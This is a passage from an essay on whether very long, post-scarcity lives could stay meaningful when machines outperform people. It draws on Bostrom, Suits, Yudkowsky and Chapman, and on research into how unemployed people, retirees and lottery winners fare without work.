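Ziesche and Yampolskiy tried to define the "fun space", the range of activities that a mind could enjoy without being bored. They represent every possible mind, and every piece of information, as a string of symbols. Their function fun(x, y) is true if mind x can turn information y into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun"), enjoys the process of working it out ("process fun"), or both.

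A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual method has novelty fun. Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, about two thousand years after Euclid proved it. Someone washing dishes yet again has neither kind of fun.

The fun space is infinite if the function is true for infinitely many pairs, and a person will never run out of fun if it is true for infinitely many pairs that include her. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove that either condition holds. They still conclude that people with longer lives or enhanced minds will have a vast space of fun, and they treat the worry about running out as answered.

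Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definitions don't support that conclusion. Taken literally, the first condition makes every new fact fun. Yudkowsky jokes about a mind that has used up all the deeper insights and has to get its thrills from learning that 845 times 109 is 92,105. By this definition, Marta would have novelty fun if she had never multiplied those numbers before, and arithmetic alone would keep her entertained forever. But Ziesche and Yampolskiy also say that many novelties bore people. If so, an infinite supply of new facts doesn't guarantee an infinite supply of enjoyable ones. The second condition is circular, because it is true whenever someone finds the process fun, and fun is what the definition is supposed to explain.

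The function also has only two outputs, yes and no, so it gives a television episode the same score as a great discovery. Two more modest conclusions still hold: enjoyment depends on the person as well as the activity, and a task that is no longer challenging can still be worth doing if it turns up something new.

### What boredom is for

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. He thinks people should seek novelty only at a middle level. Nobody needs variety in breathing, or in very general activities such as thinking and learning from evidence. But replaying the same video game level forever should bore people, even if the colours change slightly each time. A formula for learning or a list of new facts therefore doesn't show how much novelty a good life needs.

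He holds that novelty is valuable to people for its own sake, even if boredom first evolved because it made them explore. People go on wanting new things even when the old ones work. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would also explore, but only to find better ways of making them. Once further searching was no longer worth the effort, it would use the best method over and over, and that repetition would not count as a loss by its goals.

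The economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was a human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car or a new lover mainly for status. Another reader replied that these people's lives probably vary more than it looks from outside, and that they would hate anything as repetitive as one level of a game. Both could be right. People who bowl every Thursday for forty years seem to need some variety, but perhaps much less than Yudkowsky does. In a shared world, their kind of fun might also use far fewer resources.

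### Two per cent better every year

Besides variety, Yudkowsky wants people to be able to keep improving their lives fast enough that they don't get used to each improvement. In *Continuous Improvement*, he works out how long this could last. Since people may notice only proportional changes, he assumes that each year must be better than the last by a fixed percentage.

He starts by joking that if the brain had to release 10 per cent more pleasure chemicals each year for that year's best orgasm, the chemicals would collapse into a black hole within 1,200 years. A digital mind could store a larger number to represent its pleasure, but he doesn't know whether this would make the pleasure greater.

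In a more serious version, he assumes that fun grows with the cube of the brain's size and that life has to get 2 per cent better every year. The brain must then grow tenfold every 350 years. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even someone who could use all of them would run out after roughly 28,000 years.

Marta would be in trouble long before that. After ten thousand years of 2 per cent growth, her life would have to be about 10^86 times as good as at the start, and her brain about thirty-four times as heavy as Jupiter. If each year instead had to add only 2 per cent of her first year's value, her life would by then be 201 times as good, and her brain would weigh about eight kilograms. Yudkowsky likewise finds that a mind growing by a fixed amount, rather than a fixed percentage, could last until the end of the universe under many theories of how it ends.

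So a demand for percentage growth is much more likely to cut a life short than a shortage of things to do. There are grounds for dropping that demand. One reader said he would be content if his life went up and down without rising overall, as long as the swings were large enough to keep him from getting bored. Pearce's gradients of bliss follow the same pattern. Another reader distinguished boredom, which is getting tired of reading the same book every day, from habituation, which is no longer being excited about getting a new book every day. Engineers could weaken habituation and leave boredom alone. Yudkowsky usually wants to change surroundings before minds, but if people have a genetic level of happiness that they always drift back to, he would delete it "without a qualm".

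### The 162,330th cup of tea

Bostrom also distinguishes relative from absolute progress. Astral Codex Ten quotes him conceding that his lectures will probably never interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. The students no longer progress as fast in percentage terms, but they now think at a much higher level, which may make up for the slower growth.

He is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. AI could produce new works faster than one person could get through them, but that person might eventually exhaust every kind of work worth having. Astral Codex Ten explains his suggestion that they could then slightly alter their standards of what is interesting, so that they noticed finer and finer differences. This could go on for a very long time, but it comes close to Yudkowsky's game with slightly different colours.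 If Marta has to keep lowering her standard for what counts as new, she is no longer getting what she originally wanted.

Bostrom's other reply is that Marta can get some good things without novelty. Decades of study might exhaust what Shakespeare can offer her, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one she drank a century before. She can keep enjoying tea, though it seldom provides a flash of insight.

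The tea resembles Fischer's repeatable pleasures, which could keep a long life very pleasant even if it became less interesting. Bostrom compares a life that can no longer develop to a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns from the same pieces by the same rules. A person could enjoy the patterns for a very long time, but someone who wanted to understand how the kaleidoscope works would soon have nothing left to learn.

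### How long is endless?

Marta would be unlikely to live forever. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish "medical immortality", which protects people from ageing and disease, from being unable to die at all. They quote the longevity researcher Steven Austad's calculation that a medically immortal person would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If the risk stayed the same every year, Marta would have about an 18 per cent chance of reaching ten thousand. The risk of a fatal accident also weakens the worry that immortals would put everything off because there would always be time. People would live longer on average in a world that could prevent most accidents or restore them from copies, but changing projects and repeatable pleasures could plausibly be enough for a few thousand years.

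But a life that never ended could not keep producing new experiences in a mind of fixed size. A mind made of three on-off switches has only eight possible states, so by its eighth change it must have repeated one. A human brain has vastly more states, but as far as physicists know, the number is still finite. If Marta's mind never grew and never stopped changing, it would eventually return to an earlier state, which would require losing every memory she had formed since then.

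Growth would delay running out of new things for as long as there was matter to build with. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the known laws of physics rule out living forever, though he hopes those laws are incomplete. If they are complete, an endless life would have to include forgetting.

Some philosophers think forgetting would help prevent boredom. Christopher Belshaw notes that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring only to someone who remembers the previous nineteen. In *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), a man watching ornamental carp describes fish that forget everything after thirty seconds, so they can repeatedly enjoy meeting a companion of a hundred years as if for the first time. Roy Perrett finds this kind of immortality nauseating, because anyone who keeps forgetting her progress either never reaches her goal or has already reached it infinitely many times.

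Which side is right depends on why Marta wants new things. If she wants them only because boredom is unpleasant, either forgetting or Pearce's proposal to make boredom "neurochemically impossible" would solve her problem. If she values newness for itself, she has to decide what counts as new. Meeting her son's in-laws as if for the first time might be enough if she cares about the freshness of the meeting. But if she wants to know people better each year, forgetting them would take away what she wanted, even if she enjoyed meeting them again.

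## What would be the point of doing anything if machines did it better?

Marta could have new things to do for thousands of years and still see no point in doing them if a machine would do each one better. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, as opposed to shallow redundancy, in which people have lost only their jobs.

*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a standard reply to the loss of jobs, which is that people can find the good things about work elsewhere, often in better activities. Bostrom largely agrees and, Hammerton reports, wants a "leisure culture" in which people learn to get a great deal out of hobbies, sport, nature, food and conversation. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* adds that this would mean rebuilding the school curriculum, which now prepares children to be useful. But the philosopher Harvey Lederman,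 in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, describes fits of dread, about once a week, at the thought that everyone will lose their job, and wonders whether human life would lose something that nothing could replace.

Deep redundancy is harder to answer because it affects the "elsewhere" too. Marta's running and studying no longer serve a practical purpose, and even raising children might go better without her. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom as suggesting that parents could be "slightly harming" a child whenever they "indulged in some DIY parenting", because a machine could be a perfect substitute. It would never lose its temper or be tired at night.

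Bostrom told Bi that an existing relationship between two people has a value of its own, so he doesn't conclude that parents should hand their children over to machines. If a robot secretly replaced a parent and nobody ever noticed, people who care about truth in relationships could still think something had gone wrong. But as Chace points out, parenthood can't fill a very long life. If Marta lived for the 5,775 years that Austad calculated, raising a child for twenty years would take up about a third of one per cent of her life.

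### A theorem that no longer needed her

Mathematicians faced a version of this question on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Roughly, the conjecture is that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that their nine-year-old son told her she had "got cooked", because a robot had solved the problem of her whole career.

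Researchers in the field had heard rumours a month earlier. Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the first text message about it was a joke. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. If they had only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true, they could have waited a few weeks.

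Moshkovitz learned that it was true, which she had never doubted, although many of her colleagues had. She didn't immediately understand why it was true. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and described its central construction as "alien craziness". She will also never be the first to prove the result. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Aaronson as writing, after an earlier AI proof, that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

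She still thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural construction. The conjecture is already settled, but a clearer proof could help people understand it. A machine might find that one first as well. She could also imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI would help them check and carry out.

Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, admits that if the purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems, it was a bad week to be a human mathematician. By late November, after AI had produced many more proofs, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, told readers he didn't mind whether they hated the AI companies for "bulldozing our garden" or were grateful for the new view. People who did mathematics to learn what is true have gained a great deal, while those who did it because they enjoyed the work can carry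 on but can no longer tell themselves that anyone depends on their results.

Some of the distress is about jobs. In September, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, warned students at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated, and the audience was angry. A guaranteed income would have calmed some of them. But Boston Review counts mathematical research among the few remaining kinds of work that people do to express themselves, citing Henri Poincaré's description of it as a "free creative art". The standard reply to people who have lost their jobs is that they should take up this sort of activity.

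### Five lines of defence

Bostrom is still optimistic. His book describes what he calls five rings of defence against futility, each of which adds something the earlier ones lack.

The first is pleasure. Engineered bliss would feel wonderful whether or not Marta had anything to do. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but "might ultimately be the most important single thing".

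Richness of experience, or "experience texture", comes next and gives the pleasure something to be about. Bostrom compares it to traditional pictures of heaven in which people contemplate perfect goodness and respond with love. Astral Codex Ten suggests engineers could give someone the judgement of a great literary critic, or let her enjoy the elegance of scientific truths that others discovered. With a better brain, Marta could follow the proof of the unique games conjecture and find it beautiful.

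So far Marta only takes things in. The third defence adds autotelic activity, which means activity done for its own sake. For example, she might sing to herself in the kitchen. A machine could sing much better, but she would still have a reason to sing, because she does it for the sake of singing and not to have music to listen to.

People can sing without a goal, but it is hard to enjoy tennis without trying to win the point. Bostrom's fourth defence is artificial purpose, a goal adopted or designed to give someone something to strive for. His example is golf. Nobody needs a ball to be in eighteen holes, and anyone who did could put it there by hand. The golfer wants to get it there with a club, so the limit on her methods is part of her goal. Similarly, if Marta's goal is to learn Portuguese from a textbook, having the language added to her brain would not achieve that goal.

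The last defence is for people who feel that such goals are fake. It relies on social and cultural ties that call for a particular person to do something. Bostrom's simplest case involves two people. If Marta wants her son to have what he wants, and he wants her to do something herself, she has a purpose that no machine can take over. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, gave the example of a wedding speech. An AI could write Marta a very good one, but her son might still be disappointed that she hadn't put any thought into it. Cuthbertson mentions handmade presents and a child's drawing for its parents. Traditions can also give people this kind of purpose, because a family would hardly be keeping up its rituals if robots performed them.

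Bostrom also expects people to become more aware of reasons they now overlook, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these "quiet values" to stars, which nobody can see by day because the sun is so much brighter. While people are ill and poor, helping them is more urgent. In a world without those emergencies, most of the remaining reasons to act would be quiet ones, and he thinks it would make sense to care about them more than we do now.

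### The Grasshopper's utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits had reached a more extreme conclusion in *The Grasshopper* (1978), that people in a true utopia would spend their lives playing games. His hero, the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer while the ants store food, argues this to his disciples as winter comes and he starves.

Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which the table applies to climbing a mountain that Marta could fly up.

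| Part of the definition | On the mountain | If it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that makes sense apart from the game | To stand on the summit | She would just be walking about on the slopes |
| Rules about how to reach it | No aircraft, and nobody carries her | Any way up would do |
| Inefficient means, because the rules forbid better ones | Boots and rope instead of a five-minute flight | The rules would cost her nothing |
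| Acceptance of the rules for the sake of the activity they make possible | She refuses the flight so that there can be a climb | She would be travelling, like someone whose helicopter had broken down |

By this definition, the same path can be a game for Marta and a chore for a shepherd looking for a lost sheep. Once machines can find every sheep, anyone who still goes up on foot has chosen the harder way, usually for the walk itself.

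Suits makes the same point with two inhabitants of a utopia where people can get anything from machines just by thinking of it. John Striver gets bored and asks to build a house by hand. Because he could have a house at once, his carpentry is a game. William Seeker wants to be a scientist, but computers already hold all the answers. He agrees not to look them up, like someone doing a crossword without checking the solution. Moshkovitz would be in Seeker's position if she searched for her more natural proof after a machine had written it.

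Suits argues that most occupations besides playing games would lose their point. If nobody were wronged, there would be no good deeds to do, and art would have no hopes and fears to draw on. This goes too far, because talking with a friend late into the night or looking at the sea would still have a point, though neither involves trying to overcome an obstacle. Bostrom's defences allow for both.

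The Grasshopper himself has a worrying vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that if their lives are only games, those lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses and that old scientific problems need solving again, and they eventually outlaw the machines.

Thomas Hurka, the philosopher who grounded a list of goods in human nature, argued in 2006 that difficulty gives an activity value even when its goal has none. A mountain climber, for example, has to plan many steps and fit them together, and doing this well is an achievement. But Hurka also thought that a difficult activity is better still when its goal is good in itself, so on his view people in utopia could still achieve things but would lose the best kind of achievement.

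### Merging or playing

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, built on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most people would be better off without jobs, but he worries about automation in the rest of life because it cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He compares two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with machines, for instance through implants, to stay clever enough to run things. In a "virtual utopia", they give up running things and turn to games.

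Danaher sees the attraction of merging with machines, since people could go on solving real problems, but he still prefers games. People with implants might keep competing for jobs, with a better implant as the new qualification, and they would depend on whoever supplied it. Chess gives him some support. In the years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer working together could beat a computer alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. But people didn't stop playing chess, as Fortune (2026) points out, and they learned from the machines.

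A chess club would count as "virtual" in Danaher's sense because little outside it depends on who wins, though the players' skills and friendships are real. He doesn't mainly mean headsets. He also borrows Nozick's idea of a framework in which people build different worlds and move between them, so Marta would not have to share anyone else's taste in games.

A cyborg can also play games, so the two options overlap. The harder question for Danaher is whether a life of games is enough for people who wanted to do some good.

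### A dinner that somebody else would have cooked

On one prominent account, life might not be meaningful if machines did everything better than people. As Bostrom reads him, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this test, because people can no longer produce anything of value if their effort is entirely redundant.

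Whether human effort would still have a point depends on what it means to produce value. Suppose Marta cooks her son a dinner that is worth 10 to him, when the kitchen machine would have made one worth 12. In one sense she has produced something worth 10, just as a surgeon has saved a life even if another surgeon was standing by. But she has also left her son worse off by 2 than if she had let the machine cook. If producing value in the first sense is enough for meaning, deep utopia could contain plenty of it. But if meaning depends on the comparison with the machine, her cooking falls short unless the dinner is worth at least 2 more to her son because she cooked it.

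The stricter requirement also seems too demanding for the present world. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Darwin, so biologists would have had the theory anyway. Few people would say this made Darwin's work less meaningful.

Bostrom instead replies that people can orient themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating it, and that deep utopia would offer better opportunities for this than our world does. He asks why that isn't enough. His own theory is that meaning comes from an "encompassing transcendental purpose", which need not involve producing anything. Chace, who attributes the theory to Metz, explains that such a purpose takes up much of a person's time and energy and serves something beyond her everyday life.

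A nun who spends her life in prayer seems to fit this theory, but she may well believe that her prayers help people. A better test is a birdwatcher who has loved birds for sixty years but never added anything to science or saved a nest. Many people would call his life a good one, and some would call it meaningful. Fewer would call it as meaningful as Nelson Mandela's, and Bostrom's reply doesn't remove that difference.

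His second reply is that the immense pleasure and beauty of utopian lives might make up for their lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that he never weighs these goods against each other. Suppose Marta's present life scores 5 for pleasure and 7 for meaning, and a life in utopia would score 9 and 3. If the two goods count equally, both lives total 12. If pleasure counts double, the utopian life scores higher, by 21 to 17, but if meaning counts double, her present life does, by 19 to 15. We can't tell whether the exchange is worth making without knowing how much each good counts.

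### When the forecast is never wrong

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, doubts that even sport would survive. His example is weightlifting, where success depends on a person's biology and training. If scientists understood both completely, a computer could predict without error what every lifter would lift in a year's time. A few people with ideal genes would compete to follow the ideal programme, and one of them would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. It would be worse if people had robot bodies, since the owner of the best body would win.

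This would spoil weightlifting for spectators and for anyone who hoped to discover a hidden talent, but perhaps not for most people who lift weights. Nearly everyone who enters a big marathon knows they won't win, and many can predict their own time quite closely.

Players have also found ways to bring uncertainty back. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts always ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Serious players had long chosen their opening moves by lot to avoid repeating the same drawn games. Bobby Fischer, a former world chess champion, proposed shuffling the pieces at the start for a similar reason. A solved game can still be worth playing if no player can memorize the whole solution. These methods don't help weightlifting, which has no starting position to vary.

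Alexander also finds some of Bostrom's invented purposes gimmicky. In Alexander's version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then makes a difference by preventing the sadness, and the first person does so by giving the climber a purpose. Each cares about the climb only for the other's sake, so if both stopped caring, nobody would lose anything. Bostrom himself called his two-person case "a little bit hokey".

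The wedding speech is different because Marta's son would have wanted her to speak anyway. But in a plastic world he could have his disappointment removed, and then he would no longer need the speech. So the fifth defence works only among people who would rather keep such wishes.

Religious ritual seemed one of the safest examples, since a robot can't go to church for anyone. Alexander asks what would happen if people became clever enough to find out which religion, if any, is true. The rituals would lose their original point if none is, and he thinks going to church might feel like doing one's taxes if one is. The worry about church feeling like taxes is less convincing, because plenty of believers have felt certain of their faith without finding worship a chore.

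Robin Hanson objects to the whole list. He argues on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom asks the question about people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", and says little about honour, victory over enemies or having countless descendants. Games can provide some honour but not conquest, because the conqueror wants the losers to suffer a real defeat, and a utopia would have good reason not to allow that.

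### Zones without rescue

Alexander's favorite idea in the book, which Bostrom mentions almost in passing, is to have zones where utopia is suspended. If Marta fell into a crevasse in such a zone, no machine would rescue her, and she could die. Her climb would then have the danger that, for some mountaineers, makes it count. They would not be satisfied with protection that let them break a leg but kept them from being killed.

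Alexander notes that Marta may shout from the crevasse that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. He suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but leaves open whether there should also be zones without one, where nobody would rescue her however much she begged.

Ocean racing suggests that a safe word doesn't have to ruin the adventure. Sailors in the Vendée Globe, a race around the world alone and without assistance, can call for help if their lives are in danger. In 1997, the Australian navy rescued Tony Bullimore after his boat capsized in the Southern Ocean. Rescue ends a sailor's race, so she still has a strong reason to manage on her own, and hardly anyone thinks the possibility of rescue makes the race a sham. A climb with a safe word can likewise be difficult and carry a real chance of failure, so a mountaineer who insists on a zone without one wants something more than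 that.

She would also have more to lose than climbers do now. Raymond Huey and colleagues found in 2020 that about 1 per cent of first-time climbers on Everest had died in recent years. For someone with fifty years left, a 1 per cent risk of death shortens life by six months on average. If Marta could otherwise expect another 5,775 years, the same risk would shorten hers by nearly fifty-eight years. Unless she valued danger a great deal, she would probably take the safe word or stay at home.

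Alexander extends the idea to other things that utopia might spoil. People who regretted knowing too much could enter a zone that erased the knowledge. Others might farm in a place where they would go hungry if the corn failed, or live for a century as Napoleon with no memory of who they had been. The last example is a version of Nozick's experience machine in which the user chooses some hardship. Alexander adds that somebody would have to decide which zones to allow, so politics might be another source of meaning, which Bostrom barely discusses. Politics would provide little meaning, though, if machines were better at that too and people let them decide.

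### Here and now

The writers discussed so far all try to find Marta a purpose, or at least something to do. A reviewer of Bostrom's book on the blog Bayesian Investor notes that Bostrom only briefly mentions the Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger argument than his main ones. David Chapman, who writes about meaning, develops a similar thought in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026). He asks what would still matter to people after AI had brought about a eucatastrophe, a sudden turn of events that averts disaster.

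Chapman thinks people go wrong by looking for meaning outside their present experience. Some look for an eternal or cosmic meaning, and then find ordinary life disappointing by comparison. Others value what may happen one day over what is happening now. If a superintelligence satisfied every desire, there might be nothing left to hope for. He thinks this could be good, because hope distracts people from the actual world and has never worked as a way to make life meaningful.

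He also expects new meanings to replace lost ones, as they always have. Public quarrels that gripped everybody a few years ago, for example, have mostly faded, and people have found other things to care about. He holds that only a minority find their work itself meaningful, and that many others enjoy their colleagues' company instead. He suggests keeping the company without the tedium, in a much improved form of village life, though he recognises that some readers will find villages cramped and repetitive.

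Chapman may underestimate how many people think their work matters. Robert Dur and Max van Lent reported in 2019 that among 100,000 workers in 47 countries, 8 per cent thought their job was useless to society and another 17 per cent had doubts. About three-quarters thought their job was useful, although a useful job can still bore the person who does it.

His advice suits Marta's run well. She can enjoy the cold air and the quiet streets without asking what they lead to. It helps Moshkovitz less, because she spent years on a problem that often gave her nothing to enjoy except the prospect of solving it. Chapman could tell her that whatever absorbed her in those years was real, and that no machine can take it away. She would still need a reason to start another problem that might take her twenty years when a machine could solve it within days.

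## How do people fare who already need not work?

Millions of people already live without a job, though nobody has lived in a world where machines do everything better. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on five groups: unemployed people, retired people, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states, and people supported by a spouse. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know how people's well-being might change if AI did most paid work. They selected studies by judgement, but gave priority to those that followed the same people for years or used chance events such as a factory closing.

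They conclude that people can live well without paid work, though many don't. How people fare depends partly on whether they chose to stop working, whether they found elsewhere what work had given them besides money, and what their society expects and provides.

### Losing a job and leaving one

Unemployed people fare worst. Losing a job lowers people's life satisfaction and harms their mental health by more than the lost income can explain, and the harm tends to grow the longer they are out of work. Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so the best evidence comes from closures that put a whole workforce out of work at once. A 2012 study of such closures in Denmark, by Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen, found that workers' risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. If two in a thousand would normally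 have died in that first year, between three and four died after a closure. Denmark has a generous welfare system, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Unemployment affects people's daily mood less than their satisfaction with life. In 2010, Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans felt about as good over a whole day as people with jobs. They felt sadder while doing the same things, but made up for it by spending more of the day on things they enjoyed. Suppose Marta rates eight hours of bookkeeping at 5 and eight hours of free time at 7, an average of 6. If she loses her job and now rates her free time at only 6, her average over the sixteen hours is still 6. A hedonist, who counts only feelings, would conclude that she had lost nothing, even though she was much less satisfied with her life.

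In large American surveys, more than 90 per cent of retired people say they are satisfied with their lives. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Mo Wang followed Americans through retirement. Well-being hardly changed for about 70 per cent of them, fell for a while and then recovered for 25 per cent, and rose steadily for 5 per cent. He found no group whose well-being fell permanently, though he included only people who had lived about eight years into retirement, which left out many of the sickest.

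Between 20 and 30 per cent of retired people say that illness, a layoff or the need to look after someone forced them to stop working. Their well-being falls much as it does in unemployed people. Choice also matters for mothers who stay at home. Lucia Ciciolla and colleagues reported in 2017 that mothers at home who wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with mothers who had a job only because they needed the money.

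Chan and colleagues treat this as evidence that people need control over whether they work. But someone who chooses to retire probably has reason to think she will like it, perhaps because she has a garden and friends nearby. Part of the benefit may come from having a life that suits her, which she could also have had by luck, without choosing it.

### What work gives people besides money

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that a job provides, besides pay, a daily structure, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. David Fryer thought she had underrated money, because people who are short of it cannot plan their lives. Peter Creed and Stuart Macintyre tested both ideas on unemployed Australians in 2001. Money worries were the best predictor of low well-being, but status, a daily structure and a shared purpose mattered too. Contact with other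 people did not, perhaps because unemployed people often see as much of their friends and family as anyone else.

Post-scarcity would remove money worries, and older people seem to need little to replace the other things work provided. In several studies, those who volunteered for even an hour a week were better off, and volunteering for more than two hours added little. Hobbies, especially physical ones, are associated with better mental health and slower decline. Some of these benefits are probably overstated, because healthy people find it easier to volunteer and take up physical hobbies.

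Volunteering and hobbies may not replace everything that work provides. In a 2010 study, Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement significantly reduced cognitive ability. Retired people also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, although those who leave hard physical jobs with little freedom often gain some.

### Retiring from unemployment

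Suppose Marta loses her job at 58, can't find another, and starts drawing a pension at 61. She still lives in the same flat, on about the same money, and goes for the same morning run. The only obvious change is that she can say she is retired when someone asks what she does.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used 26 years of German surveys to compare how life satisfaction changed at retirement for 696 people who had been out of work for at least two years and 2,115 who retired straight from a job. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

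| | Year before retiring | First year retired |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, employed people | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Satisfaction, unemployed people | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Monthly income, employed people | €1,944 | €1,880 |
| Monthly income, unemployed people | €1,208 | €1,283 |

Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a report that unemployed people's satisfaction rose by about a third of a point when they retired, roughly twice the gain newlyweds get from marrying. They were still less satisfied than people who had worked until retirement, but a similar gap had existed before they lost their jobs.

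Hetschko and colleagues explain the gain by a social norm. An unemployed but healthy 58-year-old is expected to have a job, both by other people and by herself. At 61, that expectation no longer applies to her. They add that "it is hope that keeps them unhappy while unemployed", because someone who might still find work cannot give up wanting it.

Their incomes also rose by about 6 per cent when they retired. The researchers still found a gain after allowing for income, health and the strain of looking for work, but it was clearest in men. Unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from jobs. Among women with no earlier long spell of unemployment, the difference was close to zero. Some of the gain may have been relief at having a secure income, since a pension lasts for life while unemployment benefit can stop.

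*Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed* (Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel, 2019), a study of 2,163 people in twelve European countries, also supports the explanation. It found the same rise in wellbeing when unemployed people retired, but no significant change for home-makers or people on long-term sick leave, which makes sense if nobody had expected those two groups to be looking for a job.

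Van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2024), in *Why Life Gets Better After Age 50, for Some*, compared countries and generations with different earliest pension ages. They estimate that the expectation to work harms unemployed men in mid-life about as much as being widowed does, and that the harm eases as other men their age retire. Chan and colleagues estimate a 23 per cent fall in depression, with no significant rise in state payments or social activity.

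Unemployment also hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are out of work too. This is encouraging for a world without jobs, where nobody could look down on Marta for not having one. But losing a job raised the Danish workers' risk of death more in areas where unemployment was high.

Public support also makes a large difference. One study found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. In America, people with savings coped better, while in Europe savings made no difference, presumably because the state already provided some of the security that Americans had to provide for themselves. Attitudes to work also differ between America and Europe, so public support may not explain the whole gap.

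### What lottery winners feel

Lottery winners show what happens when people get money without the shame of unemployment. The most famous evidence for hedonic adaptation comes from a study of them, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. The three psychologists expected the winners' happiness to be limited because ordinary pleasures would seem dull after the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures that money bought would become routine.

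"Lottery Winners and Accident Victims: Is Happiness Relative?" (1978) reports interviews with 22 people who had won at least $50,000 in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 of their neighbours, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the neighbours at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things than the neighbours did. The accident victims averaged 2.96, so the popular claim that they were as happy as anyone else is wrong.

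The study was tiny, and 48 per cent of the winners it approached did not take part, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and received 3,362 responses. They compared players who had the same chance of winning but drew different prizes, so only luck determined who won more.

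Life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher for every $100,000 won, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, someone would need to win about half a million dollars to gain as much satisfaction as the unemployed Germans gained by retiring. The benefit had not faded among people who had won at least eleven years earlier, for whom it was 0.058 standard deviations. Winners' satisfaction with their finances seemed to account for most of the benefit.

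The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been due to chance. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted Brickman's result to the same units, it came to 0.014 per $100,000, almost the same as their own figure of 0.016 for happiness. But Brickman had so few winners that the true effect could have been anywhere from about −0.035 to 0.063, a range that includes both no effect and one as large as the Swedish rise in life satisfaction.

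The newer evidence shows that wealth leaves people lastingly more satisfied with their lives, contrary to the popular story that lottery winners soon end up where they started. But wealth may do little for how people feel from day to day. The Swedish survey reached nobody within five years of winning, so it could have missed an early burst of joy. People don't get used to everything. Replication Index (2026) points to couples who are still happy together after fifty years, which a theory of complete adaptation cannot explain. People also adapt only partly to long unemployment, since their feelings recover but their satisfaction with life stays low.

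### What they did with their time

In several American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, most often those who found their jobs rewarding or thought of work as central to who they were. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours. Over a lifetime, winners use only about 11 per cent of their winnings to make up for working less. The Swedish winners spent the rest slowly, often put it into safe investments, and still had much of it more than ten years later.

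Chan and colleagues take this as a sign of how much people value work for reasons other than pay. But few of the Swedes could have afforded to stop working. A prize of $100,000 pays about $6,000 a year for twenty years, and only eight of the 3,362 responses came from people who had won more than $1 million.

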